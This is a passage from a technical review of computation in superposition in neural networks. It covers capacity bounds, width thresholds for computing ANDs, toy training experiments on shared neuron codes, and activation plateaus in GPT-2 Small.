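The construction worked, but only for a few layers. With one small network active, the average error was lower than from guessing the mean for the first four rotations, but not for the fifth. The post's formula predicts a mean squared error of only about 0.03 at the fifth rotation, compared with 1 for guessing. The worst of the 557 small networks failed by the third rotation, or at the first when three were active at once.

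The formula fails because it assumes errors stay too small to switch on inactive neurons. Once some do switch on, they let more noise through, which switches on still more neurons. According to an author's comment below the post, the theory works when T(w/d)² is below 0.004. At this width that allows 250 small networks, exactly as many as would fit without sharing. If the same threshold holds for wider networks, a width of 10,000 would allow 25,000 small networks, ten times as many as would fit separately.

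A correction layer could remove errors from the indicators by rounding them to their two allowed values. The rotated vectors can point in any direction, so the layer could not correct them unless the designer restricted them to a fixed set of angles. The construction can therefore include continuous features, but their errors accumulate with depth.

Its extension to transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, is mostly a plan. Transformers have a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, and attention blocks, which move information between tokens. The corrected calculations cover neither, although *Circuits in Superposition 2* says its results should carry over to networks with a residual stream if the embedding is changed. The 2024 version included a residual stream and said the extension to transformers should be straightforward, but its error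 bounds for attention were unfinished. Softmax and layer normalisation, two nonlinear operations in transformers, might help suppress noise, but Linsefors and Bushnaq had not investigated this.

### What an analyst would look for

If trained networks are built this way, single neurons are a bad place to look for the algorithm. In the layout with 557 small networks, each large neuron serves about 13 of them. Weights are shared much less. Each small network uses 576 of the million weights between two layers, so each weight serves only about 0.3 small networks on average. An analyst who could find the groups of weights that work together would recover the small networks, and with them the algorithm. This is one motivation for parameter decomposition.

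Features would then be only part of the description. The construction doesn't restrict how a small network represents information internally, so several of its neurons can be active together in a code that doesn't give each concept its own direction. A sparse dictionary might recover some directions from such a network without showing which of them belong to the same computation. A small network could also be spread over more layers of the large network than it has, so the activations in any one layer would include many partly computed results.

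In this analysis, the largest source of noise first appears in the second layer, so toy experiments with one computational layer can't show how a network would deal with it. In a preliminary experiment in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, small trained networks connected each circuit to only a few neurons when noise was added to their inputs, but not otherwise. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) analyses a trained one-layer network and leaves open whether anything like a correction layer would appear in a deeper one.

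Bushnaq doubts that real models come close to the theoretical capacity. In *Rotations in Superposition* he describes very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, into independent components. The model rarely seemed to have more of the simplest components than neurons in a layer, let alone the square of that number. He expects wider models to have more components relative to their neurons. Language models may also need fewer independent circuits than their knowledge suggests, because everything that leads to the answer "Paris" could share one lookup. If he is right, analysts will have far fewer circuits to find than the theory allows, but a theory of packing in so many circuits will explain less of what the models do.

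## Lower bounds and exact thresholds on what a layer can compute

The constructions so far show that certain widths are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer neurons. Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds for computation in superposition in 2024, and a revised version of their paper appeared at ICLR in 2026. Their argument starts from the fact that a network's weights can hold only so much information, a limit that also applied to the embedded small networks.

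### Counting tasks

Suppose a network receives three Boolean features and has to output them in a prescribed order. There are six possible orders, so an architecture that can produce any of them by changing only its weights needs at least six weight settings. Two bits of weights allow only four settings, so the network could not produce at least two of the orders. In general, an architecture that can carry out any of N tasks needs about log₂ N bits of weights for nearly all of them. A few tasks can have shorter descriptions, but there are so few short bit strings that fewer than one task in 500 can have a description ten bits shorter than log₂ N.

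Each task in the paper's main family is an ordered list of m′ ANDs, each combining any two of m features. If m and m′ are both a million, there are about 500 billion possible pairs for each AND. It takes 39 bits to specify one pair and about 39 million bits to specify the list. The number of bits grows as m′ log m′, and if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must too. A square matrix between two layers of d neurons has d² weights, so the width has to grow as √(m′ log m′). At eight bits per weight, a single matrix for the list of a million ANDs needs a width of at least 2,200 neurons, though four matrices could hold the same information at half that width. Adler and Shavit also state the result as a limit on capacity, with d neurons able to compute at most about d²/log d outputs of this kind.

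Storage needs only about log m′ neurons because random directions work equally well whatever the features mean. A computing layer needs more because its weights must encode which inputs each output combines.

The argument makes no assumption about the activation function or the wiring, and it still works if the network makes some mistakes. If a network may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the same weights can serve two tasks only when the tasks differ on at most 2ε of the inputs. We therefore count only tasks that differ from one another on more than 2ε of the inputs. Putting a million features in a prescribed order, with one feature active at a time, requires about 18.5 million bits for perfect accuracy. Allowing errors on 10% of inputs only reduces this to about 14.5 million.

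Whether the outputs have a fixed order matters more. If the network may produce its million ANDs in any order, perfect accuracy requires about 20 million bits instead of 39 million, and the bound that allows for errors grows only as m′. The features inside a trained network have no prescribed order, so the weaker bounds may be the ones that apply. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest results may overstate the limits in such cases.

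### A bound on families of tasks

Hänni and colleagues' layer for universal AND can be much narrower than √(m′ log m′) without contradicting the bound. It always computes the AND of every pair in the same order, so there is only one task and the weights don't have to encode which task it is. If a network has to compute a particular million of those ANDs, that choice has to be stored somewhere. In the universal AND setting, it would be stored in the readouts, which have d weights per output and don't count towards the layer's width. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the network has to write the chosen outputs back into d neurons with a d-by-d matrix, so the choice has to fit in d² weights.

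A trained language model also carries out just one task. A counting argument shows that nearly all tasks in a family need many weights, but it can't show that a particular task does. The model's task probably needs many weights if it involves millions of unrelated combinations, but a much smaller network might be enough if the combinations follow regular patterns. The bound is therefore better evidence about how large an architecture should be than about how many features a particular model computes.

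### A construction that almost reaches the bound

Adler and Shavit also designed networks whose width grows as √m′ log m′, only a factor of √(log m′) above the lower bound. Ignoring constants, a million ANDs take about 20,000 neurons, compared with a minimum of about 4,500. Each input feature writes to its own random set of about log m neurons, and the network reads the feature by averaging that set. The network then computes the ANDs through one of two kinds of channel:

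- **Output channels.** Each AND has its own random set of about log m′ neurons, and both of its input features write to that set. With a bias of −1, these neurons output 1 when both features are active and otherwise 0, apart from interference.
- **Input channels.** Each input feature has its own random set of neurons, and the network reads an AND from the neurons where two sets overlap, as in the universal AND construction.

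Whether input or output channels work better depends on how many outputs use a feature, which the paper calls the feature's influence. Suppose the layer has 20,000 neurons and each output channel uses 20 of them. A feature that takes part in 10,000 ANDs would make 200,000 connections through output channels and disturb nearly every neuron whenever it was active. Input channels avoid this because the feature has only one set of neurons. But they create more background activity, so they suit a small number of heavily used features.

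The construction counts a feature as heavy if it takes part in more than m′^(1/4) outputs (about 32 when m′ is a million). It uses output channels for ANDs of two light features and input channels for ANDs of two heavy ones. Mixed pairs need a further division and an extra gate that detects when two heavy features are active together. After each step, the network averages over each channel, writes the results in a fresh random code and removes the remaining noise with ReLUs. This makes the outputs exact, so the construction can be repeated to any depth.

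The √m′ growth is better than the m^(2/3) in Hänni and colleagues' theorem on deep circuits, but the width depends much more heavily on sparsity. The basic version allows only two active inputs. Allowing s active inputs multiplies the width by about s·2ˢ·log m, which is about 480 for three active features out of a million. Using one neuron per AND would take only 50 times as many neurons as the basic version, so, ignoring constants, the construction no longer saves neurons at s = 3.

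Some assumption of sparsity is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit point out that if a single layer could compute lists of ANDs on dense inputs with far fewer neurons than outputs, the orthogonal vectors conjecture would be false. This conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory, is that no algorithm can find a perpendicular pair in a long list of Boolean vectors much faster than by checking every pair.

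### Sharp widths for a random dictionary

Results that ignore constants can't tell us whether a particular layer is wide enough. *The Ball and the Box*, from October 2026, gives exact constants for a narrower case. Each of m Boolean features has a random direction in d dimensions, with normally distributed entries. A random set of s features is active, and the activation vector is the sum of their directions. For every pair of features, a separate threshold unit adds the two linear readings and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a bias shared by all the units. The paper does not try to reduce the number of units, which is m(m − 1)/2. Its results show how large d, the width of the vector that stores the features, must be for all of these units to work.

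The main formulas follow from the size of the interference. A reading is about 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, plus interference of typical size √(s/d). The largest of n random normal values is about √(2 ln n) times their typical size. So, in units of √(s/d), the largest interference is about a = √(2 ln s) among the active features and b = √(2 ln m) among the inactive ones.

With one member of a pair active, the total should be 1 but can be as high as 1 + (a + b)√(s/d). With both active, it should be 2 but can be as low as 2 − 2a√(s/d). The bias has to lie between these two extremes, which is possible only if (3a + b)√(s/d) is less than 1, so the width has to exceed s(3a + b)². If the bias is halfway between 1 and 2, the first case is stricter and the width has to exceed 4s(a + b)².

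These widths make every output correct on a typical input. The paper also calculates the width at which the expected number of wrong outputs falls to zero. When the inputs are so sparse that ln s is negligible compared with ln m, all four thresholds become simple multiples of s ln m. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's formulas for a million features with 50 active.

| Requirement | Bias | Very sparse limit | Limit at m = 10⁶, s = 50 | First-order formula at m = 10⁶, s = 50 |
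|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors vanish | 3/2 | 16 s ln m | 11,100 | 14,200 |
| Every output correct | 3/2 | 8 s ln m | 5,500 | 13,000 |
| Expected errors vanish | Best | 4 s ln m | 2,800 | 9,800 |
| Every output correct | Best | 2 s ln m | 1,400 | 9,300 |

The limits differ by a factor of eight, but the first-order formulas differ by only about 1.5, because with 50 active features ln s is still more than a quarter of ln m. Using the limit of 2 s ln m to size this layer would make it almost seven times too narrow.

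Recovering the features takes less width than computing their ANDs. A threshold unit for a single feature only has to separate an active reading from an inactive one, which takes s(a + b)² dimensions, or about 3,200 in the example. A network could therefore recover all the features and then compute exact ANDs from the clean values, using about a third of the 9,300 dimensions the direct method needs. But the recovered features would occupy a million separate units, so they would no longer be in superposition. Hänni and colleagues' correction layers avoid this by cleaning up the shared code directly.

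The first-order formulas are accurate only when s is very large, and at this size they give values that are too high. The paper's refined formula puts the centre of the transition at about 6,000 dimensions, where the layer would get every AND right on only about 15% of inputs. A rough calculation for 9,300 dimensions gives about 90%. The paper's simulations use more active features. With s = 1,024, about 1.1 trillion features and 369,072 dimensions, a near-optimal bias made every output correct on 3,984 of 4,096 random draws. A bias of 3/2 at the same width did so on only two.

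### Why the two error criteria differ

A network can be correct on nearly every input and still have a large expected number of errors, because different ANDs use the same readings. With a million features, 50 of them active, a bias of 3/2 and 13,000 dimensions, the typical noise is about 0.06. About once in 2.4 million inputs, some active feature has a reading of 1.35 or more. That feature then produces a false AND with every inactive feature whose reading is above 0.15, and there are nearly 8,000 of those. These rare inputs raise the average number of errors even though nearly all inputs have none.

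The ball and the box are the sets of noise values that matter under each criterion. About sm pairs have exactly one active member. Each of these pairs has an active error and an inactive error, which we can plot as the coordinates of a point. If all these pairs had independent noise, their points would fill a disc of radius √(2 ln(sm)), in the same units as before, and the largest sum of the two errors would be √2 times that radius, or 8.4 in the example. But the pairs share only s active readings and m inactive ones. On a typical input, no active error is much larger than a and no inactive error is much larger than b, so the points stay inside a rectangle and the largest sum is a + b, or 8.1. A calculation of expected errors uses the disc because it also counts the rare inputs whose points fall outside the rectangle.

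The difference is enormous in a simulation with 1,024 active features and a total number of features that has 193 digits, a size the paper describes as a mathematical stress test. At 1.5 times the threshold width, all 4,096 simulated draws were entirely correct, but the expected number of wrong outputs was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The outcome depends on only a few extreme readings, so this case could be simulated without building the network. With 1.1 trillion features and 1.1 times the threshold width, 78% of draws were entirely correct, while the expected number of errors was 31. For a million features with 50 active, switching between the two criteria changes the required width by less than 10%, so the choice of bias matters more.

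The average fraction of wrong outputs is a much weaker measure than either. It is small whenever d is much larger than s, however many features there are, because almost all pairs contain no active feature and are easy to get right.

### How many features a linear readout can reach

These thresholds assume that the active features are chosen at random. Someone who knows the directions could instead choose features that all shift the same reading the same way, and the interference would then grow in proportion to s instead of √s. A layer that computes every AND correctly on all such inputs needs a width that grows as s² log m.

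The same difference appears when the task is only to read the features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one: linear representation, which means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility, which means that a linear readout can recover the features from that vector. Classical results in compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) show that a width of about s log(m/s) is enough for linear representation with a suitable nonlinear decoder. Garg and colleagues show that for one layer of linear readouts and thresholds to recover every possible set of s features, the width must be at least about s² log(m/s)/log s, whatever the feature directions, provided s is below √m. Ignoring constants, a million features with 50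 active need a width of about 500 for the nonlinear decoder and 6,300 for the linear one.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) ask how many features can be active at once if the directions are random and the width is fixed. According to *The Ball and the Box*, they found that for m features in d dimensions, the largest number of active features that one threshold layer can recover in every combination is between about √(d/log m) and √d. With a million features and 10,000 dimensions, that is between about 27 and 100, again ignoring constants. If the active features are random, the first-order formula for recovery allows about 140.

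For fixed s, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width even if every feature must be linearly accessible, but doubling s divides the exponent by roughly four. Shi and colleagues note that bounds on width that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, input distributions or error tolerances.

### Depth, learned directions and correlated features

The sharp thresholds apply to a single layer, and passing on its results can take far more dimensions than computing them. When 50 features are active, 1,225 of their pairwise ANDs are true. If the layer gives every possible AND a random direction in the next vector, then by the paper's formula that vector needs about 150,000 dimensions for the next layer to read them all with few expected errors. Computing them takes about 10,000 dimensions. A real network would only pass on the ANDs it uses. The paper also gives a sufficient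 width for deeper circuits, but its proof adds up the chance of error at every reading and does not cover error correction or the reuse of directions. An exact threshold for two layers would have to account for errors in the second layer that share a cause in the first. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* also leaves open how several layers can work together.

Training might find better directions than random ones. The paper proves that other independent random entries, such as +1 and −1, give the same leading formula for the expected number of errors with a bias of 3/2. It leaves open whether the thresholds for getting every output right also hold for these entries, and it has no such result for learned directions. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary from 2024 had roughly 34 million units, with roughly 300 active at once. For Boolean features in those numbers, the first-order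 formulas would require about 26,000 dimensions to recover the features and 77,000 to compute every AND. A model with narrower layers could still work if it used better directions, computed fewer ANDs or tolerated more errors.

Without linear representation, the width can be much smaller. For example, if features 3 and 5 are active, a network could store the coefficients of the polynomial (y − 3)²(y − 5)², which is 0 at 3 and 5 and at least 1 at every other whole number. To detect whether two features are both active, a threshold unit can add the polynomial's values at their two numbers and check that the total is below ½. That total is a linear function of the coefficients, and s active features require only 2s coefficients. The scheme is unusable in practice, because with 50 active features out of a million the coefficients can have 600 digits, and even a tiny relative error would ruin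 the result. But it shows that the dependence on log m comes from storing features along random directions and reading them with simple thresholds, not from the task itself.

Real features also tend to occur together, whereas the thresholds assume that every set of s features is equally likely. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks can arrange correlated features so that interference helps reconstruction. If two features have overlapping directions, each raises the other's reading, which is usually correct when the two usually occur together. The same overlap could make an AND harder to compute, because a feature that occurs alone still raises the other's reading, and the AND has to reject that case.

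## Whether training finds these solutions in small networks

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. It can settle on any solution with low loss, including one that ignores half the features. Small networks are a good place to check whether training finds suitable weights, because the experimenter chooses the features and can inspect every weight.

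### Absolute values of 100 features

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each feature was usually 0 and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. A final ReLU set any negative outputs to 0. Training minimised the squared error, with each feature weighted 0.8 times as much as the one before it.

Computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two neurons per feature, so the network could handle only 20 features without sharing neurons between them. When each feature was active at least 30% of the time, every neuron handled a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons handled several. At 1%, the most important features mostly had their own neurons while the others shared, and at 0.1% all the neurons were heavily shared.

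Some neurons were shared unevenly between features. In the paper's illustration, a neuron reads feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −½, then writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If feature 1 is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so it correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. If feature 2 is −1, it correctly adds 1 to the second output and wrongly adds only ¼ to the first. A second neuron corrects the large error by pushing the second output far below zero whenever feature 1 is positive, and the final ReLU turns the result into 0. As a result, the network misses feature 2 when both features are active.

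Elhage and colleagues drew their conclusion from the pattern of weights and did not compare the network's loss with the loss of a network without shared neurons. The first 20 features carry about 99% of the total importance, so ignoring the other 80 would have raised the loss very little. The experiment shows that training can produce shared neurons that compute something, but not how well those neurons serve all 100 features.

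### A network that seemed to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They wanted a test case for parameter decomposition, so they trained 50 neurons on 100 features, each active 1% of the time with a value between −1 and 1. The target for each feature was x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carried x to the output, so the neurons only had to compute ReLU(x).

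The obvious baseline gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower squared error than this baseline and treated all 100 features about equally. It seemed to be computing in superposition, but Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should. They called the phenomenon "compressed computation" to distinguish the two.

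*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) confirmed their suspicion and traced the advantage to the residual connection. The network stored the features along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where two directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection added a little of every other feature to each output. The target contained no such leakage, so the neurons had to cancel it. Their actual task was to compute ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of small, random-looking numbers that mixes the features.

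Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this task, which let them vary M. The network reproduced the original results, but with M set to zero it no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. To test whether the mixing had only helped training find a good solution, they also continued training a network on clean targets after it had been trained with mixing. Its loss went straight back to the baseline, which rules out that possibility.

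Stronger mixing lowered the loss until the entries of M reached a typical size of about 0.03, after which the loss rose again. Braun and colleagues had chosen 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the baseline at that width and did worse at smaller ones. A width of 100 would have given overlaps of about 0.1, well above the roughly 0.03 that gave the lowest loss.

### Why squared error doesn't reward sharing

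Two features and one neuron are enough to show how mixing can produce a false positive. Suppose that only one feature is active at a time and that each output should be the ReLU of its own feature. The neuron can compute the output for feature 1 only, or it can add the two features and write half of its activation to each output. In the second case, if feature 1 is 1, both outputs are ½ when they should be 1 and 0. The table gives the average loss of each solution with the best output weights. In the middle column, each target also includes 0.1 times the other feature.

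| Solution | Squared error | Squared error with mixing | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve one feature, neglect the other | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| Share the neuron | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.013 |

With clean targets, sharing and neglect give the same squared error. Mixing the targets favors sharing, because each feature should then raise the other's output slightly, so part of what was an error from sharing is now correct.

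The same limit applies to 50 neurons and 100 features. The output is a weighted sum of 50 fixed directions, one per neuron, so every output lies in a 50-dimensional subspace. If one feature is active with value 1, the correct output is a unit vector along that feature's axis. The squared distances from the 100 unit vectors to any 50-dimensional subspace add up to at least 50. A network that computes 50 features perfectly and outputs zero for the rest has a total error of exactly 50. Sharing neurons among features can't lower this total when only one feature is active at a time, whatever nonlinear function the neurons use.

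With mixing, the 100 correct outputs are no longer perpendicular, and some subspaces fit them better than others. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions in which the combined target, the identity plus M, was strongest. They also used a matrix factorisation to build weights from M alone. These weights beat the baseline over a range of mixing strengths but did not match the trained network's loss, so part of the network's solution remains unexplained.

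The absolute-value network avoids this limit because its final ReLU means its outputs don't have to lie in a subspace. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the network can make unwanted outputs negative before that step without adding to the loss. A network with a purely linear output can't do this.

### Fourth-power loss produces a shared code

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Heimersheim also co-wrote the two earlier papers. The network again had 50 neurons and 100 features, but the features were now active 2% of the time, and the network only had to output the ReLU of each one.

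Trained on squared error, the network computed half of the 100 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. As the table suggests, the fourth power penalizes one large error much more than several small ones. Every other exponent tried between 2.5 and 8 had a similar effect. The network trained on the fourth power had a fourth-power loss about 28 times lower than a network that ignores half the features. Adding a constant offset to the ignored outputs, to imitate a bias, only reduced this factor to 26.

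The learned weights form a simple code. Each feature has a large positive weight, about 0.34, to between 5 and 7 neurons and a small negative weight, about −0.02, to the others. Each neuron has large positive weights from 10 to 12 features. Two features typically share at most one of these neurons, so the full set of active neurons identifies a feature, though no single neuron does. These sets closely resemble the random subsets in the layers Hänni and colleagues designed, although those layers compute ANDs of Boolean features.

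Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the network uses the code by moving the neuron activations produced by one feature onto the neurons that belong to another feature with a code of the same length. In every case, the largest output was the second feature's. Which neurons are active therefore determines which feature has the largest output, and the exact activations matter much less.

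They then replaced the weights with a description that uses three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a feature's code, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output weights. The output weights are the pseudoinverse of the input weights (the closest thing to an inverse for a non-square matrix), multiplied by that scale. The description also needs a list of the neurons in each feature's code, but an invented list works nearly as well.

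| Code used with the three numbers | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random, 5 neurons per feature | 1.90 |
| Balanced, so every neuron serves equally many features | 1.67 |
| Random, with overlaps between codes reduced | 1.36 |
| Taken from the trained network | 1.13 |
| Balanced, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |

This is about as complete as any explanation so far of a trained network that computes in superposition. The remaining 12% or so comes from variations in the weights and small departures from the pseudoinverse. Neurons that serve more features have lower weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the large weights. But the best weights vary almost as much for a balanced code, where every neuron serves the same number of features, so differences in the number of features can't be the whole reason.

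The outputs are also too small, because scaling everything down reduces the leakage into inactive outputs. When a feature is active alone, its output is only about 0.81 of the correct value. The subspace limit still applies, so with one feature active at 1, the squared error must average at least 0.5. The feature's own output contributes only about 0.04, so at least 0.46 must come from the 99 outputs that should be 0, which puts their typical error at 0.07 or higher. On single features, the code is therefore no better than neglect by squared error. It does better under the fourth-power loss only because that loss gives small errors so little weight.

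The fourth power is arguably more relevant to the theory. An epsilon-linear representation limits the largest error, and a network that neglects half its features has readings that are wrong by 1. A higher exponent gives more weight to the largest errors, so it brings training closer to the standard in the proofs.

The evidence still comes from one layer and one very simple function. With 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were again nearly equal across features, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether the same code appeared. When they compressed the 100 features into 50 dimensions before passing them to the layer, the errors were less even. This is a concern because a real layer would usually receive compressed inputs.

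Gibson's 2026 LessWrong post "Neural networks learn bloom filters" offers some independent support. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, it describes a one-layer network trained to report which inputs are active, whatever their size. (A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, in which each member switches on several shared bits.) That network also learned a binary code, and nearly the same details remain unexplained. Gibson's earlier post, "Ping pong computation in superposition" (2025), describes a hand-designed network that passes a continuous value through one of many small circuits sharing a wider network, with no error as long as only one circuit is active. This is further proof that such solutions are possible, but it isn't evidence that training finds them.

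### Dense circuits for universal AND

Training does not always produce sparse codes. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on universal AND. In the standard version, a network with 1,000 neurons had to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 Boolean features, exactly three of which were active at a time. Each feature had its own input and each AND had its own output, so only the neurons had to be shared.

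In the learned solution, every neuron takes input from every feature. Each neuron's weights take just two values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which features get which value. For any pair of features, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. The table gives a neuron's activation in each group when the bias is 0.05 and no other features are active.

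| Active features | Both weights positive (A) | Only the first positive (B₁) | Only the second positive (B₂) | Both negative (C) | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly the AND. Other active features add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over all the neurons in each group. A different combination of the same four groups gives OR, XOR or any other function of the two features. The network kept this dense arrangement even when it had enough neurons to give every AND its own.

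The loss helps explain why sharing does better here despite the squared error. With three active features, 3 pairs are true, 291 have one active member and 4,656 have none. Newgas weighted the errors so that these three groups counted equally. An error on a true AND adds as much to the loss as 97 errors of the same size on pairs with one active member, or 1,552 on pairs with none, so small errors spread over thousands of false ANDs add very little.

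Newgas also offers an approximate argument that dense weights are less noisy than the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. The variance of a reading grows as s²/d for the dense circuit and as s/(√d (log m)²) for the sparse one, so the dense circuit should have lower variance when s is small compared with √d/(log m)². This argument can't settle much at the size of the experiment, because √d/(log m)² is only 1.5 with natural logarithms, and the formula for the sparse construction would connect each neuron to 67% of the features, which isn't sparse. Weight decay is a simpler explanation for the dense weights, because a penalty on the squares of the weights favours many small weights over a few large ones.

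The solution breaks down when inputs are less sparse. With 10 or more active features, especially when there were no more neurons than features, some networks learned to output about 0.4 times the sum of the two features, which is only a linear approximation of the AND. Others left the first layer's weights at their random starting values and relied entirely on the readout.

This second outcome also raises the question of how much the successful networks depend on training the first layer. When Newgas froze that layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout read the neurons in much the same way. Learning the two-valued weights improved the loss by only a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues proved that random layers already make every AND readable, and the readout here has 10 million weights compared with 100,000 in the first layer. The experiment shows that training can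 use a layer to compute more ANDs than it has neurons, but it is weaker evidence that training organises the layer for that purpose.

### Reading a formula from the weights

An analyst would learn little from a single neuron's weights in Newgas's networks, but has a better chance when a network computes a few particular ANDs instead of all of them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and a single output on a hidden logical formula. The formula divided the 16 variables into eight pairs and was true if both variables in at least one pair were true.

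Adler and colleagues could see the formula once they sorted the weights by sign. Among the neurons that raise the output, the two members of a pair had nearly identical weights. For example, variables 3 and 11 both had positive weights to the same six neurons. Adler and colleagues call such a set of neurons a feature channel. Variables 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs, shared only two of these neurons, so together they produced a much weaker signal. Among the neurons that lower the output, paired variables tended to have weights of opposite sign. These neurons respond, and so lower the output, when only one member of a pair is present.

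A simple procedure then recovered the formula without running the network. It ignores the signs of the first-layer weights and matches each variable with the one whose weight sizes correlate most closely with its own. It can ignore the signs because paired variables have weights of similar size in both kinds of neuron. Adler and colleagues tried ten random formulas for each combination of network size and training set size. The procedure recovered nearly every pair whenever the network had enough training data to learn the formula well.

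This is a small working example of reading an algorithm from weights, but the problem was easy. The analyst knew what each input meant and that the formula consisted of separate pairs. The network also didn't need superposition, since it had 16 neurons for eight ANDs, but it shared neurons anyway. Adler and colleagues suggest that there are many more solutions with overlapping channels than with separate neurons, so training is more likely to find one.

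They also tested whether the networks could handle more ANDs than neurons. These formulas had 32 variables and between 2 and 64 clauses, each an AND of four variables. The networks had 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. With 4 clauses and 64 neurons, an average of 14 output-raising neurons had positive weights from all four variables of a given clause, compared with about two if the signs were random. But each clause had only about two such neurons by the time errors began to build up, at about one clause per neuron. That is well below what the constructions show is possible. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the networks did not really achieve superposition, and they found no sign of an alternative strategy once the channels ran out.

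In one experiment, the hidden formula was an AND of ORs, but the network learned a logically equivalent formula, the negation of an OR of ANDs. Reading the weights therefore revealed the network's own method, which differed from the formula that had generated the data. In another experiment, 128 neurons had to detect four consecutive 1s in a string of 128 bits. Adler and colleagues used the channels to find where the runs were, and located every run exactly on 83% of inputs. When they used the channels only to tell whether an input contained a run, they missed 7.7% of the positive cases, while the network itself missed 1.7%. The channels leave out the neurons that lower the output, and those neurons clearly contribute to the computation.

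### When a lower loss is evidence

The main reason to think the 2025 network computed in superposition was that it beat the baseline, but a network can do that in other ways, such as mixing. Bhagat and colleagues found another way when features were active at least 20% of the time, even with clean targets. The network gave half the features their own neurons and added a roughly constant offset to the outputs for the other half. Predicting a feature's average value gives a lower loss than always predicting zero, so the network beat the baseline without any shared computation.

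A convincing case needs a comparison with the best solution that doesn't share neurons, on a task where sharing neurons is the only possible source of advantage. It also needs the error for each feature, since an average can hide that half of them are missing. Interventions such as the transplant test show whether the network uses the proposed code. The network trained on fourth-power loss passes all these tests, which makes it the strongest example so far.

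Training seems to favour sharing neurons between features when small errors on inactive outputs add little to the loss. A final ReLU reduced the loss from these errors in the absolute-value network, and the fourth-power loss and Newgas's weighting did so in other experiments. With squared error, clean targets and a linear output, the small errors from sharing add up to as much loss as ignoring features does, and the networks ignored half their features. Sparsity was necessary for sharing in several of these experiments, but it wasn't enough.

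It is unclear which case a language model resembles. A layer inside one has no loss of its own, so how much a small error raises the model's loss depends on what later layers do with it. If they suppress small errors, as an error-correction layer would, training should favour sharing. If they add up many readings without a cut-off, the layer may do better by computing fewer features more accurately.

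## Signs of computation in superposition in language models

To test whether a language model's later layers suppress small errors, researchers can slightly change an earlier layer's activations and check how much of the change reaches the output.

### Flat regions around activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran this test on GPT-2 Small. They gave the model ten-token passages of web text and took the last token's activation vector before the second of the model's twelve layers. They rotated this vector towards a random direction without changing its length, then ran the remaining layers on the result. They measured the effect with the KL divergence between the new and original predictions, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

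The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When the rotation started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions changed immediately. Heimersheim and Mendel call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

Error correction would explain the plateau. On their rough figures, a real activation has about 100 active features out of 20,000, so a random perturbation adds a little noise to thousands of inactive ones. If the model removes noise below some threshold, its output stays the same until the noise exceeds that threshold. A perturbation towards another real activation affects fewer features, but each more strongly, so it should leave the plateau sooner. It did, but Heimersheim added a note in September 2024 that the choice of baseline might explain most of this difference.

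A commenter on the post argued that any accurate model should have plateaus, with or without superposition. Similar inputs produce similar activations and usually call for the same prediction, so a model sensitive to every small variation would often be wrong. Training gives no such reason for stability around random vectors, which never occur in practice. Heimersheim agreed that plateaus can't distinguish a model with superposition from one without it, but replied that accuracy doesn't explain how the layers suppress small changes.

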